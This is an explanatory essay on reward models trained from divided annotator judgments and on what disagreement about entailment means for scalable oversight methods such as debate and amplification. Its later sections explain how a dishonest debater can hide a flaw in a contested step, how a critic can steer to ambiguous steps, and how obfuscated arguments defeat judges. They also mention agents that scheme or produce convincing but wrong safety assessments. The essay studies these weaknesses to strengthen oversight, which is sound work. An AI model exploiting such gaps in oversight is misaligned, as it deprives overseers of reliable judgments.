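The developer decides what the reward model should predict and, separately, how to turn those predictions into rewards. A reward model can learn that 55% of people accept a claim, and the developer can still choose to reward only claims that nearly everyone accepts.

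### What a split vote does to the reward

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It turns the scores of two answers, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Only the gap between the scores matters. If d is the gap and a share p of annotators prefers A, the average loss is:

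L(d) = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d))

The loss is lowest when the model's probability matches the human share, p, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. If d is the reward gap, then σ(d) = p, or d = ln(p / (1 − p)). A 60–40 split therefore implies a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

If the developer keeps only the majority label, p becomes 1 and the loss is −ln σ(d), which is 0.51 at a gap of 0.41, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. A larger gap always lowers the loss, so the gap stops growing only because training ends, because the developer penalises large scores, or because the same model has to fit other pairs. If the developer keeps all the votes, a gap of 3 gives a loss of 1.25, well above the minimum of 0.67.

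Unanimous votes cause the same trouble even when the developer uses every vote. A 95–5 split implies a gap of 2.94 and a 99–1 split a gap of 4.60, but a 100–0 split implies no finite gap. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) therefore recommends comparing answers that are fairly close in quality.

A model can also learn about splits in opinion from a dataset with one vote per pair, provided it treats similar pairs alike. If it memorises each vote, it will become too certain. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's image experiments, the loss against the human labels rose from 0.50 to 0.67 when they kept each randomly drawn label for 50 passes through the data instead of one.

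The reward gap, d, then determines how far training shifts the language model towards A. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual objective, which is to maximise the reward minus β times a penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(d/β). If the model was originally equally likely to give either answer and the gap is 0.41, it will give A 60% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.1. Training against a reward model that has learned a 60–40 split perfectly can therefore still produce a language model that almost never gives the answer 40% of people preferred.

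A single score for each response also doesn't show why people split. The gap between the scores for A and B is 0 if half of people strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, but it is also 0 if nobody cares and everyone picks at random.

### Reward models on pairs that divide people

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined how real reward models handle contested comparisons, using two datasets of chatbot answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each with preferences from four people, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each with ratings from three to five people. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone's preference was slight.

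The researchers read samples of these pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement. A pair can have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
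| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of these causes are matters of taste or policy, which supports the researchers' view that the disagreement isn't just noise. Only the last row is close to entailment. People may disagree about an error because some of them missed it, in which case a developer learns little about what people value from a preference for the answer with the error.

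Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on the majority labels and on all the votes. They report that both versions favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. To measure this, they treated a small gap between the two answers' scores as a sign that the pair was contested. Given one strongly contested MultiPref pair and one agreed pair, this method would identify the contested one 46% of the time after training on majority labels and 44% after training on all votes, compared with 50% for guessing.

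The result is consistent with the arithmetic of the 60–40 split, which describes a pair whose votes the model has seen. On a new pair, the model has to predict from the text whether people will disagree, and it may give a detailed answer a high score either way. Training on all votes made the models less confident both on pairs where people disagreed and on pairs where they agreed. On MultiPref, the average probability they gave to the favoured answer on pairs where people agreed fell from 0.79 to 0.67. The measure also somewhat exaggerates the models' confidence, because it counts the gap in favour of whichever answer the model scored higher, so random errors in the scores look like preferences.

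The researchers' remedy is a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer's reward. They treat the difference between two rewards as a bell curve and divide the curve into intervals, one for each label annotators used. A difference within 0.5 of zero is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a strong preference.

A developer who asks only "A or B?" gets a 50–50 split both when people are indifferent and when they are divided into two opposing camps. Letting people report ties and strong preferences distinguishes the two cases. Suppose the difference people see in quality between two answers averages zero. If its standard deviation is 0.3, about 90% of people should call the pair a tie. If it is 3, only 13% should, while 31% should strongly prefer each answer.

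On MultiPref, the new model identified the contested pair 62% of the time and predicted which answer people preferred as accurately as before. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the whole distribution of ratings identified the contested pair 65% of the time. Both results are better than chance, but a developer who relied on these models would still miss many contested pairs.

AI judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, a judge named a winner for 74% of the pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73% of those they agreed on. Zhang and colleagues also looked at six ambiguous benchmark requests where one model had asked the user to clarify. The response asking for clarification lost five times. Six cases are very few, but a judge that penalises requests for clarification might also penalise a model for saying that a source leaves a question open.

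### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what a single score represents when it is learned from groups of annotators who judge differently. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or how strictly they read. They prove that if annotators compare all pairs of answers equally often, Bradley-Terry training ranks the answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating each of the others.

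Borda count can rank an answer first even though most people prefer another one. Suppose a model can state a contested claim as fact, state it with a caveat, or leave it out. Sixty per cent of readers think the source supports the claim and prefer these options in that order. The other 40% prefer the caveat, then leaving the claim out, then stating it as fact, so Borda count ranks the caveat first.

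Stating the claim as fact beats each alternative 60% of the time, so its Borda count (its average win rate) is 0.6. The caveat beats the plain statement 40% of the time and omission every time, for an average of 0.7. Omission averages 0.2. The reward model will therefore score the caveat highest, although 60% of readers prefer the plain statement. If the developer had left omission out of the comparisons, the plain statement would have scored highest.

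Many people would be happy with the caveat, but the developer never chose that result. It depends on which alternatives happened to be in the data. Averaging also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer omission to the caveat, the caveat's average would fall to 0.4 and the plain statement would come first. An and Du (2026) argue more generally, in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, that a loss function acts as a voting rule whether or not its designers think of it as one.

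Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their average value to people if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer and the noise isn't too unusual. Random slips that are equally common on every item would fit this description, but disagreement about entailment doesn't, because some claims divide readers much more than others. Without such assumptions about the noise, no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone, however many it has.

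Their alternative, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and the other a probability for each of several fixed scores. They tested both on data in which half the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness, with no labels to distinguish them. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. The "cautious" rows rank answers by the lowest 1% of their predicted scores instead of the average.

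| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25% | 68% |
| Mean and variance, average score | 31% | 68% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | 20% | 66% |
| Fixed scores, average score | 32% | 66% |
| Fixed scores, cautious | 13% | 66% |

Predicting a distribution and then averaging it made the reward models slightly worse on jailbreaks. The improvement came from the cautious rule, which requires a learned distribution. However, the disagreement in this experiment came from two known sets of instructions, and readers who disagree about the same claim probably don't divide so clearly into groups.

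### Several reward models

A developer could train several reward models that score answers differently, instead of one model that gives a range of scores. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls such a group pairwise calibrated if, for each pair of answers, the share of models that score an answer higher matches the share of people who prefer it. If people split 60–40 between A and B, five equally weighted models would match them if three scored A higher and two scored B higher.

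Finding a perfectly calibrated group of reward models is provably computationally intractable in general, but a small group can provably come close. For example, if each of k models copied the preferences of one randomly chosen person, the expected squared error would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of people who prefer a given response. With 25 models, that is at most 0.01, which means a typical error of at most 10 percentage points.

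The researchers train one reward model, measure where it misses the human shares, train the next to correct those errors, and repeat. On four datasets, groups of two to four models often matched the shares better than any single reward could, but the researchers count a single reward as preferring one answer 100% of the time. On a 60–40 pair, its squared error is therefore at least 0.4² = 0.16, even if it is a Bradley-Terry model whose gap of 0.41 predicts the split. So the experiments don't show that a group of reward models predicts human shares better than one model trained on all the votes.

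The main advantage of a group of reward models is that each can train its own language model, so minority preferences survive the optimisation that would otherwise remove them. Halpern and colleagues suggest that a developer could then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick a model at random. Picking at random might suit stories or recipes, but if 55% of readers think a source supports a claim, it would tell about half of users that the source does and the rest that it doesn't. Showing every user both readings would be more honest, because it would reveal the disagreement.

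The members also don't have to match real groups of people. Many different mixtures of opinion produce the same vote shares on every pair, and the votes alone don't show which mixture is right.

### Estimating how far people disagree

A similar ambiguity affects models that predict a mean and a variance. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that pairwise votes can't determine the scale of the scores. If the average gap between two answers is 0.25 and the standard deviation of the difference is 1, about 60% of people should prefer the answer with the higher mean. Multiplying both numbers by ten doesn't change that prediction, and neither does adding a constant to every mean.

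Rescaling or shifting all the scores doesn't affect a cautious ranking, in which a developer ranks answers by their mean score minus some multiple of the standard deviation. These changes do matter if the developer rewards only answers above a fixed score or adds the reward to another one.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra yes-or-no labels per answer, one for whether its quality is above a low threshold and one for whether it is above a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 84% of people would put an answer above the lower one and 50% above the higher one. Then the mean must be 1 and the standard deviation about 2. If 98% instead of 84% would put it above the lower threshold, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is only about 1. For entailment, the two questions could be whether a claim is plausible given the source and whether it definitely follows.

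The extra labels improved accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark. A small Llama model trained on MultiPref scored 73% without them and 78% to 82% with them. But the labels came from stronger AI models rather than people, so the gain may come more from information about quality in those labels than from a better estimate of human disagreement.

The same study directly compares training on majority labels with training on vote shares, which is rare. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25. PPE-P is a second benchmark.

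| Training data | Labels | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | Vote shares | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Vote shares gave better probabilities on PPE-P, but three of the four models still did worse than always predicting 50% would have. On RewardBench, neither kind of label consistently produced more accurate models. Vote shares had the clearest advantage when the researchers used the rewards to train a language model. The models trained with the majority-label reward and with mean-and-variance rewards without the extra labels both soon got worse, according to a separate reward model used in place of human judges. This was one experiment with a very small language model.

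A mean and a variance describe a single bell curve, which can't represent two separate camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this restriction with a method from image generators. Its reward model starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt and answer, until a score remains. Each run can end at a different score, so 32 runs form a distribution that may have several peaks.

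The researchers compared these distributions with repeated human ratings of the same answers from HelpSteer2. They also tested a crude alternative that gives every answer the dataset's overall distribution of ratings. For helpfulness, the diffusion model was closer to the human ratings than this alternative on all three measures of distance. For correctness, it was closer on one measure and slightly farther on the other two.

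Correctness is the closest measure to entailment in these reward studies, so the weaker result for correctness matters here. People disagreed about correctness almost as often as about helpfulness. Their ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale for 42% of the answers. The model's distributions had several peaks for 55% of these answers, but also for 38% of the answers on which people nearly agreed.

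A chatbot trained with the diffusion model's reward scored 74.8 on one benchmark, compared with 73.6 with an ordinary reward. The researchers normally average the 32 scores, so the gain probably comes from a better average rather than from using the disagreement.

### Two claims from the same source

Entailment can also be used directly as a reward. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained models to write summaries that an entailment model classified as consistent with the article. The distributional methods have not been tested this way. Siththaranjan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, Halpern and colleagues, and Fang and colleagues all worked with preferences between answers, where people may reasonably want different things, so applying their results to support judgments requires some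 extrapolation.

Suppose a model can add one of two claims to a summary. Of 100 people, 95 think the source supports claim A and 55 think it supports claim B. B is slightly more useful to the reader, so A earns 0.5 points for usefulness and B earns 0.6. The developer adds a reward for claims that the source supports.

With a majority reward, both claims earn 1 point for support. Adding their usefulness scores gives totals of 1.5 for A and 1.6 for B, so training favours B, even though 45 of the 100 people rejected it. If the support reward is instead the share of people who accept the claim, the totals are 1.45 for A and 1.15 for B. B would then need to be more than 0.4 points more useful than A to win.

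Over many summaries, rewarding the majority label can shift a model towards contested claims, but only if those claims tend to be more useful. Suppose a fifth of the claims a model could make are contested but have majority support, and usefulness follows a bell curve. If contested claims are no more useful than others, they will make up a fifth of what the model writes. If they are half a standard deviation more useful on average, and the model picks the most useful of 16 candidates, they will make up 37%. Contested claims are likely to have some advantage, because readers learn more from a claim that goes a little beyond its source than from one that repeats it. Roit and colleagues warn of the reverse effect, that rewarding consistency can make summaries less informative or closer to copies of the article.

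The choice between majority labels and the distribution matters less when panels are small. A five-person vote would label claims like B as supported only 59% of the time. A reward model trained on many such claims could learn from the inconsistent labels that they are risky, if it detected what they have in common. Larger panels would label these claims more consistently, so their majority labels would reveal less of the disagreement.

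A reward based on the share of readers who accept a claim can also encourage better wording. In the Paddy Power example, readers who took the statement as an excuse will reject "the company apologised". If the model instead writes that a spokesperson called the tweet a joke and said no offence was meant, almost everyone will accept the claim, which is nearly as useful.

The example relies on people judging each claim separately, which provides information that comparisons lose. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to accept or reject each of three answers to a prompt, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority approved at least two answers. Random approval at the participants' overall rate of 65% would produce about the same result, so the 79% isn't evidence of a hidden pattern. But choosing only the best answer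 to each prompt would often have meant rejecting another acceptable one.

### Choosing what to reward

A developer who knows the shares can turn them into a reward in several ways. The table shows the reward each of the two claims would receive for support.

| Rule | Claim A, 95% accept | Claim B, 55% accept |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1 | 1 |
| Share who accept | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Share minus 0.4 standard deviations | 0.86 | 0.35 |
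| 1 point if at least 80% accept | 1 | 0 |
| Lowest 1% of judgments | 0 | 0 |

The last rule halved the jailbreak rate for Siththaranjan and colleagues, but it fails badly here. Their scores were graded, while a judgment of support is usually yes or no. If more than 1% of people reject a claim, the lowest 1% of judgments are all rejections, and the claim scores zero. Careful annotators get about 8% of easy items wrong, so almost every claim would score zero. Using the lowest 20% instead would give A a point and B nothing, as the 80% threshold does.

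A threshold can reflect how much harm mistakes do. If an unsupported claim does four times as much harm as a supported one does good, a claim is worth making only when the chance that it is supported exceeds 4/5. Estimating that chance from the share of people who judge the claim supported is reasonable when readers are all somewhat unsure, as with Sir James's nod. It is less reasonable when readers are confident but divided between two readings, and the model should then specify the reading.

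Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation is a milder form of caution. Wang and colleagues used the 0.4 in the table to choose the best of several answers, and accuracy improved by less than 0.4 percentage points in every test. They gained more by setting aside the 30% of cases in which the model was least certain. Accuracy on the rest rose by about 3 points on tests of correctness and by 5 to 7 points on tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer could send such cases to people or leave them out of training.

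Yan and colleagues combine the reward from a best-guess model with that from the harshest of several models, giving the best guess a weight of 0.4 in a small demonstration. If the best-guess model accepts both claims and the harshest model accepts only A, then A earns 1 and B earns 0.4. They argue that over a long training run it is safer to score answers too low than too high, but that relying entirely on the harshest model leads to mediocre results. This seems right for claims about a source, because the model being trained can usually find another good claim if one is scored too low, but will keep making a bad claim that is scored too high.

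### The case for the majority label

None of these rules can correct a mistake that most people make. The hospital item was accepted by 97 of 100 people, even though "said the report" was invented. It would pass an 80% threshold, earn more than claim A under a share reward, and also be rewarded under a majority rule. This is therefore an objection to relying on unaided annotators under any rule.

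The majority label does better when a minority is simply wrong. Suppose 90% of people correctly accept a complicated claim and 10% misread it. The majority label ignores the misreadings, but a reward based on the share of people who accept the claim penalises it for them. A model trained on that reward will learn to prefer claims that are easy to check, and may also learn to avoid numbers, exceptions and long sentences. Plainer writing is often better, but some sources can't be summarised accurately without exceptions. Giving the same reward to every claim that at least 80% of people accept avoids most of this problem, because a complicated claim with 90% acceptance then earns as much as a simpler one with 97%.

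Estimating a distribution also takes more labels. With five labels per claim, the estimated share of annotators who accept B has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and with 100 labels it is still 5 points. A cautious rule can work with fewer labels. If the developer rewards only claims that at least four of five annotators accept, A will pass 98% of the time and B 26% of the time. This rule needs no more labels than a majority vote of five, under which B would pass 59% of the time.

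Developers may not need to retrain a model that has already learned from majority labels. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, adjusted such models after training so that their probabilities better matched the share of annotators who chose each label. In tests on cyberbullying severity, abuse and irony, this captured most of the benefit of training on distributions. The standard adjustment divides a model's scores by one number. For example, if a gap of 3 between two scores implies 95% agreement, but only 73% of people agree on such pairs, dividing the scores by 3 corrects the prediction.

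Dividing every score by 3 helps a reward model less than it appears to. It doesn't change which answer ranks higher, and it affects the language model's training exactly as tripling β would. It also doesn't help the developer tell a contested pair from an agreed one with the same score gap. On ChaosNLI, Kohli's model was clearly better at recognising contested items after training on full distributions, so entailment may need the extra labels more than the three tasks that Bisharat and colleagues studied.

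A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could collect 20 judgments on each of a few thousand claims about news articles, then train one reward model on the majority labels and another on the share of annotators who chose each label. They could then use each reward model to train a copy of the same language model, with and without a threshold, and ask new readers to judge the summaries. Some of those readers should have the full article and unlimited time, because a summary that persuades hurried annotators may still be wrong.

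## What does disagreement about entailment mean for scalable oversight?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes scalable oversight as reducing harder problems to easier ones "where human judgment can be relied upon". Many of these easier problems are questions of entailment, and careful people may disagree on a fifth of them.

### How a debate ends in a question of entailment

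Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for two AI models and a human judge:

1. Both models see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most true and useful information.
4. One model's gain is the other's loss, and training rewards winning.

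"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two models are asked where to go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument because a strong debater is assumed to have used a better one if it had it. The method depends on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

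Suppose a model writes a long report on gambling companies and concludes that Paddy Power apologises when its advertising offends people. A second model disputes this. The first cites the deleted tweet, the second replies that the company never apologised for it, and the first quotes the spokesperson: "It was a joke, and no offense was meant." The judge has nothing left to look up but still has to decide whether the quotation supports the claim, and readers disagree about that.

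Some debates end in a fact that anyone can check, such as the version number of a software library, while others end in a logical step. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long. The debate narrows to four statements about mathematical objects the judge has never heard of. The debaters accept the first three, so the judge only has to decide whether the fourth follows. A careful person might be able to tell from the form of the sentences alone, but arguments in ordinary language rarely have such a clear form.

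Task decomposition also relies on human judgments of entailment, though it involves no opponent. In a method called amplification, a person splits a question into subquestions, a model answers them, and the person works out the original answer from the model's answers. The developer trains the model on the result and repeats the process with harder questions. At every level, the person has to decide whether the answer to a question follows from the answers to its subquestions.

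The original proposal left open whether people are good enough judges. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) suggests that debate may correct the mistakes of good judges but make those of weak judges worse. It describes an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which the judge misunderstood the question and picked the dishonest side. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so never corrected it.

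### Ten steps at 90%

Suppose an argument has ten steps, and two qualified judges agree about each step 90% of the time. If their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all ten steps 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Valjakka and colleagues' annotators reached about 90% agreement on short answers. Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators agreed on roughly 80% of claims about news articles. At that rate, two judges would agree on all ten steps 11% of the time.

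Judges who disagree about a step can still reach the same verdict on the whole argument, since both may reject it for different reasons. But judges who agree on most steps can still often disagree on the verdict. Suppose two judges each independently accept 95% of steps, and accept a ten-step argument only if they accept every step. They will agree on about 90% of steps, but each will accept the whole argument about 60% of the time, and they will reach the same verdict about 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

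These figures depend heavily on the assumption that disagreements at different steps are independent. At 90% agreement, the judges disagree about an average of one step per ten-step argument. They would never agree on a whole argument if every argument contained exactly one disagreement, but they would agree completely on 90% of arguments if all the disagreements fell in the other tenth. Real disagreements probably cluster to some extent, because several steps may depend on the same ambiguous phrase.

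### One disputed step

Debate avoids most of this compounding. Irving and colleagues say that a debater needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case, so the judge rules on one disputed step. If judges agree about that step 90% of the time, their rate of agreement on the ruling is 90% whether the argument has ten steps or a thousand.

However, the debaters choose which step to dispute, and they have reasons to choose a contested one. Suppose every step of an argument is sound, a fifth of the steps are contested, and a randomly chosen judge accepts 95% of the clear steps and 55% of the contested ones. A critic who challenges a step at random will win 13% of the time. But a ten-step argument has an 89% chance of including a contested step, and a critic who looks for one will win 41% of the time. A dishonest author can use the same weakness by hiding a flaw in a step that 55% of judges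 would accept. The author will then win 55% of the time, even if the critic challenges that step.

Honest debaters will also tend to dispute contested steps, because there is little point in disputing a step the judge is almost certain to accept. If 20% of steps are contested and debaters dispute a contested step ten times as often as a clear one, contested steps will make up 71% of the disputes.

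Irving and colleagues discuss a related problem. A losing debater may gamble because only winning counts, just as a losing Go player may start a risky fight. They suggest letting the judge award a score between −1 and 1, so that debaters have no reason to make risky moves that lower their average score. This wouldn't stop a critic from steering towards contested steps, because doing so raises the critic's average score. In the example above, the critic's expected score is −0.9 for a clear step and −0.1 for a contested one.

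The critic may also be right to raise the contested step. If 45% of careful readers don't think the quotation is an apology, the report's conclusion is weakly supported, and its readers should know that. The problem is that a judge who is forced to choose rewards one debater as if the question had a clear answer.

No study seems to have measured disagreement about entailment inside a debate. The closest recent evidence with human judges is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which reports that accuracy rose from 41% before a debate to 58% after. On related subtopics it rose from 51% to 58% (p = 1.0), so there is no good evidence that the benefit carried over. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate gives a weaker judge better reward labels than simpler methods do. Neither result shows how often two judges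 of the same debate would disagree about its last step. To find out, researchers could ask 20 people whether the final disputed step of each debate follows, and ask the same about a random step from the same argument. If debates tend to move towards contested steps, people will disagree more about the final step than about the random one.

### What the theory requires of a judge

Irving and colleagues' mathematical model treats the judge as a function that takes a statement and returns true or false. They prove that with such a judge and perfect play, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger than the class of problems a judge could solve alone. They present this as an analogy, since real people are less consistent. A function always gives the same answer to the same statement, but the 100 people who judged the parachute pair split evenly.

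In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) allow for this kind of split by treating human judgment as a random oracle, which answers yes to each question with some fixed probability, independently each time. In their example, a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and has to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. The model excludes one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would see a flaw in it. If a second model objects, human raters vote on the study. The first model wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

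This is a good way to treat a contested item, because the model only has to predict the split, not be on the winning side. But the theorem has two conditions that contested steps can easily violate.

The first condition limits how sensitive the conclusion is to human judgments. If the probability of a yes changes by at most ε on every question, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K × ε. The number of human judgments needed grows with K². For an argument whose ten steps must all hold, K can be about 10. If judges are almost certain to accept every step, lowering each probability by one percentage point lowers the probability of accepting the whole argument by nearly ten percentage points.

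Even with K = 1, the published protocol would need about 20 million judgments on a disputed question. That number comes from constants chosen to make the proof work, and a practical version could use far fewer. But estimating a 75% share to within five points, with 95% confidence, takes about 290 people.

The second condition is that the full procedure answers yes more than two-thirds of the time when yes is correct, and less than one-third of the time when no is correct. If judges accept each of ten steps 90% of the time, they accept the whole argument 35% of the time, which is between the two limits, where the theorem guarantees nothing. A single step that 55% of judges accept can have the same effect.

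A developer could poll a large panel on each step and follow the majority, which would make the verdict on most steps a nearly certain yes or no. But when readers are almost evenly split, small changes in their opinion would greatly change the likely verdict. With 101 judges and an even split, a change of one percentage point in the share of readers who accept a step changes the panel's chance of accepting it by about eight percentage points.

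The model also takes human judgment as the standard of correctness, so the invented words "said the report" don't count as a mistake if 97% of people accept them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) separates systematic error from noise, because enough sampling can overcome only noise. Disagreement about entailment may be neither, because there may be no single right answer.

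### Arguments that can survive a weak step

A dishonest debater can also split an easy question into hard ones. Suppose a quick test shows that a large number isn't prime, and a debater claims that it is. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of these ten claims must be false, but neither debater can tell which without factoring the number, and that may be impractical. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

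Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address this problem by giving the two debaters different jobs. A prover splits the claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right about the direction, its reward grows with the size of the error. The debaters repeat this with smaller subclaims until a human judges the last one. In the example of the large number, the estimator can give each range a 10% probability of containing a factor. A prover that can't find the factor can't reliably earn a reward by challenging those estimates.

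A correct argument must be stable to win, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, for some fixed ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If an argument has ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, the highest possible value for ten subclaims. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels, so three levels would take on the order of 64 debates for ρ = 4 and 1,000 for ρ = 10.

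A conclusion that draws on many sources can therefore hold up when a few of them are contested, but a chain of reasoning can't hold up when a few of its steps are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people are right to distrust arguments that depend very precisely on many imprecise judgments. If the prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its case even when the conclusion is true, which makes the method less useful but doesn't let a false argument win.

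That protection still relies on the final human judgment, which the model again represents as a fixed yes or no. A developer could define the right answer as the one most readers would choose, but on an item near 50–50, even two panels of 100 readers may choose different answers. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single prover, but its computations also query an oracle, so contested answers would still be a problem.

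### Whether smaller questions are easier

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) question whether splitting up a task always leads to questions that people can answer. They consider a plan to have AI agents research how to make the next generation of AI safe. They argue that even agents that aren't trying to sabotage the work could produce a convincing safety assessment that is wrong. They distinguish crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree, from fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree.

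They write that current oversight methods assume one person can give a clear and correct judgment on each subtask. Their counterexample is the subtask of judging how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether a new agent is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. The judge has to decide how strongly a result supports a claim, and experts may still disagree about that after the rest of the task has been split up.

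Bowkis and colleagues conclude that decomposition is useful as long as each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the original task, and that nobody yet knows how often this holds for alignment research. If the judge has to rule on every subtask, the subtasks need to be much easier. Suppose a judge would get the whole question right 70% of the time. If the question splits into ten subtasks and one wrong answer spoils the result, the judge has to be right about each subtask 96.5% of the time to do equally well. A debate judge rules on only one step, so anything above 70% would be an improvement, provided the debaters pick out the step that matters.

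A smaller question also isn't always easier, as the parachute pair shows. Adding a photo or a paragraph of context to short pairs didn't clearly reduce disagreement.

Bowkis and colleagues also warn about pieces of evidence that depend on the same assumption. Suppose ten experiments each seem sufficient to support a conclusion, and each has a 10% chance of failing to support it. If those chances are independent, all ten will fail only once in ten billion cases. If the experiments all depend on the same reading of "deceptive", all ten could fail 10% of the time. A judge who checks them one by one may never notice that they share this reading.

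### Letting the models settle the dispute

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models try to resolve their disagreement instead of defending fixed positions. In each round, they identify the crux, the premise or inference they disagree about. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. Once they agree, or after five rounds, a weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

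Jiang and colleagues used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models had disagreed and one was right. They tested two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were also models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, so no people took part.

| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate between fixed positions | 49.2% |
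| Two separate explanations | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models and datasets, and the gain was statistically significant in eight. But debate is a weak comparison, since choosing between the two models' answers at random would score 50%. Always accepting the better model's answer in each pair would have scored 64.6%, although a developer may not know in advance which model is better.

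The judge had little influence. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 such cases. In some of those cases the models had agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. When GPT-4o was paired with Claude, the method helped the weakest judges but did slightly worse than debate when the judge was stronger.

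The method also assumes that the models are mostly honest, that they have a reasonable sense of when they are right, and that each question has a right answer. A contested entailment question may not have a right answer. Two models could agree that the Paddy Power statement was an apology, and a judge who trusted them would not learn that many readers disagree. The crux would still be useful to a human judge, especially if the models also had to report the interpretation they rejected.

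### Panels and verdicts of "unresolved"

Irving and colleagues suggest that a majority vote of several judges may be better than one judge. Voting reduces careless mistakes, but it hides real disagreement among readers. If 55% of readers accept a step, a panel of 101 will accept it about 84% of the time, which makes the step look better supported than it is. Irving and Askell add that voting makes bad judgment worse when most judges are more likely to be wrong than right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors, which adding judges with the same bias won't correct. Panels of AI judges have a similar problem because their errors overlap.

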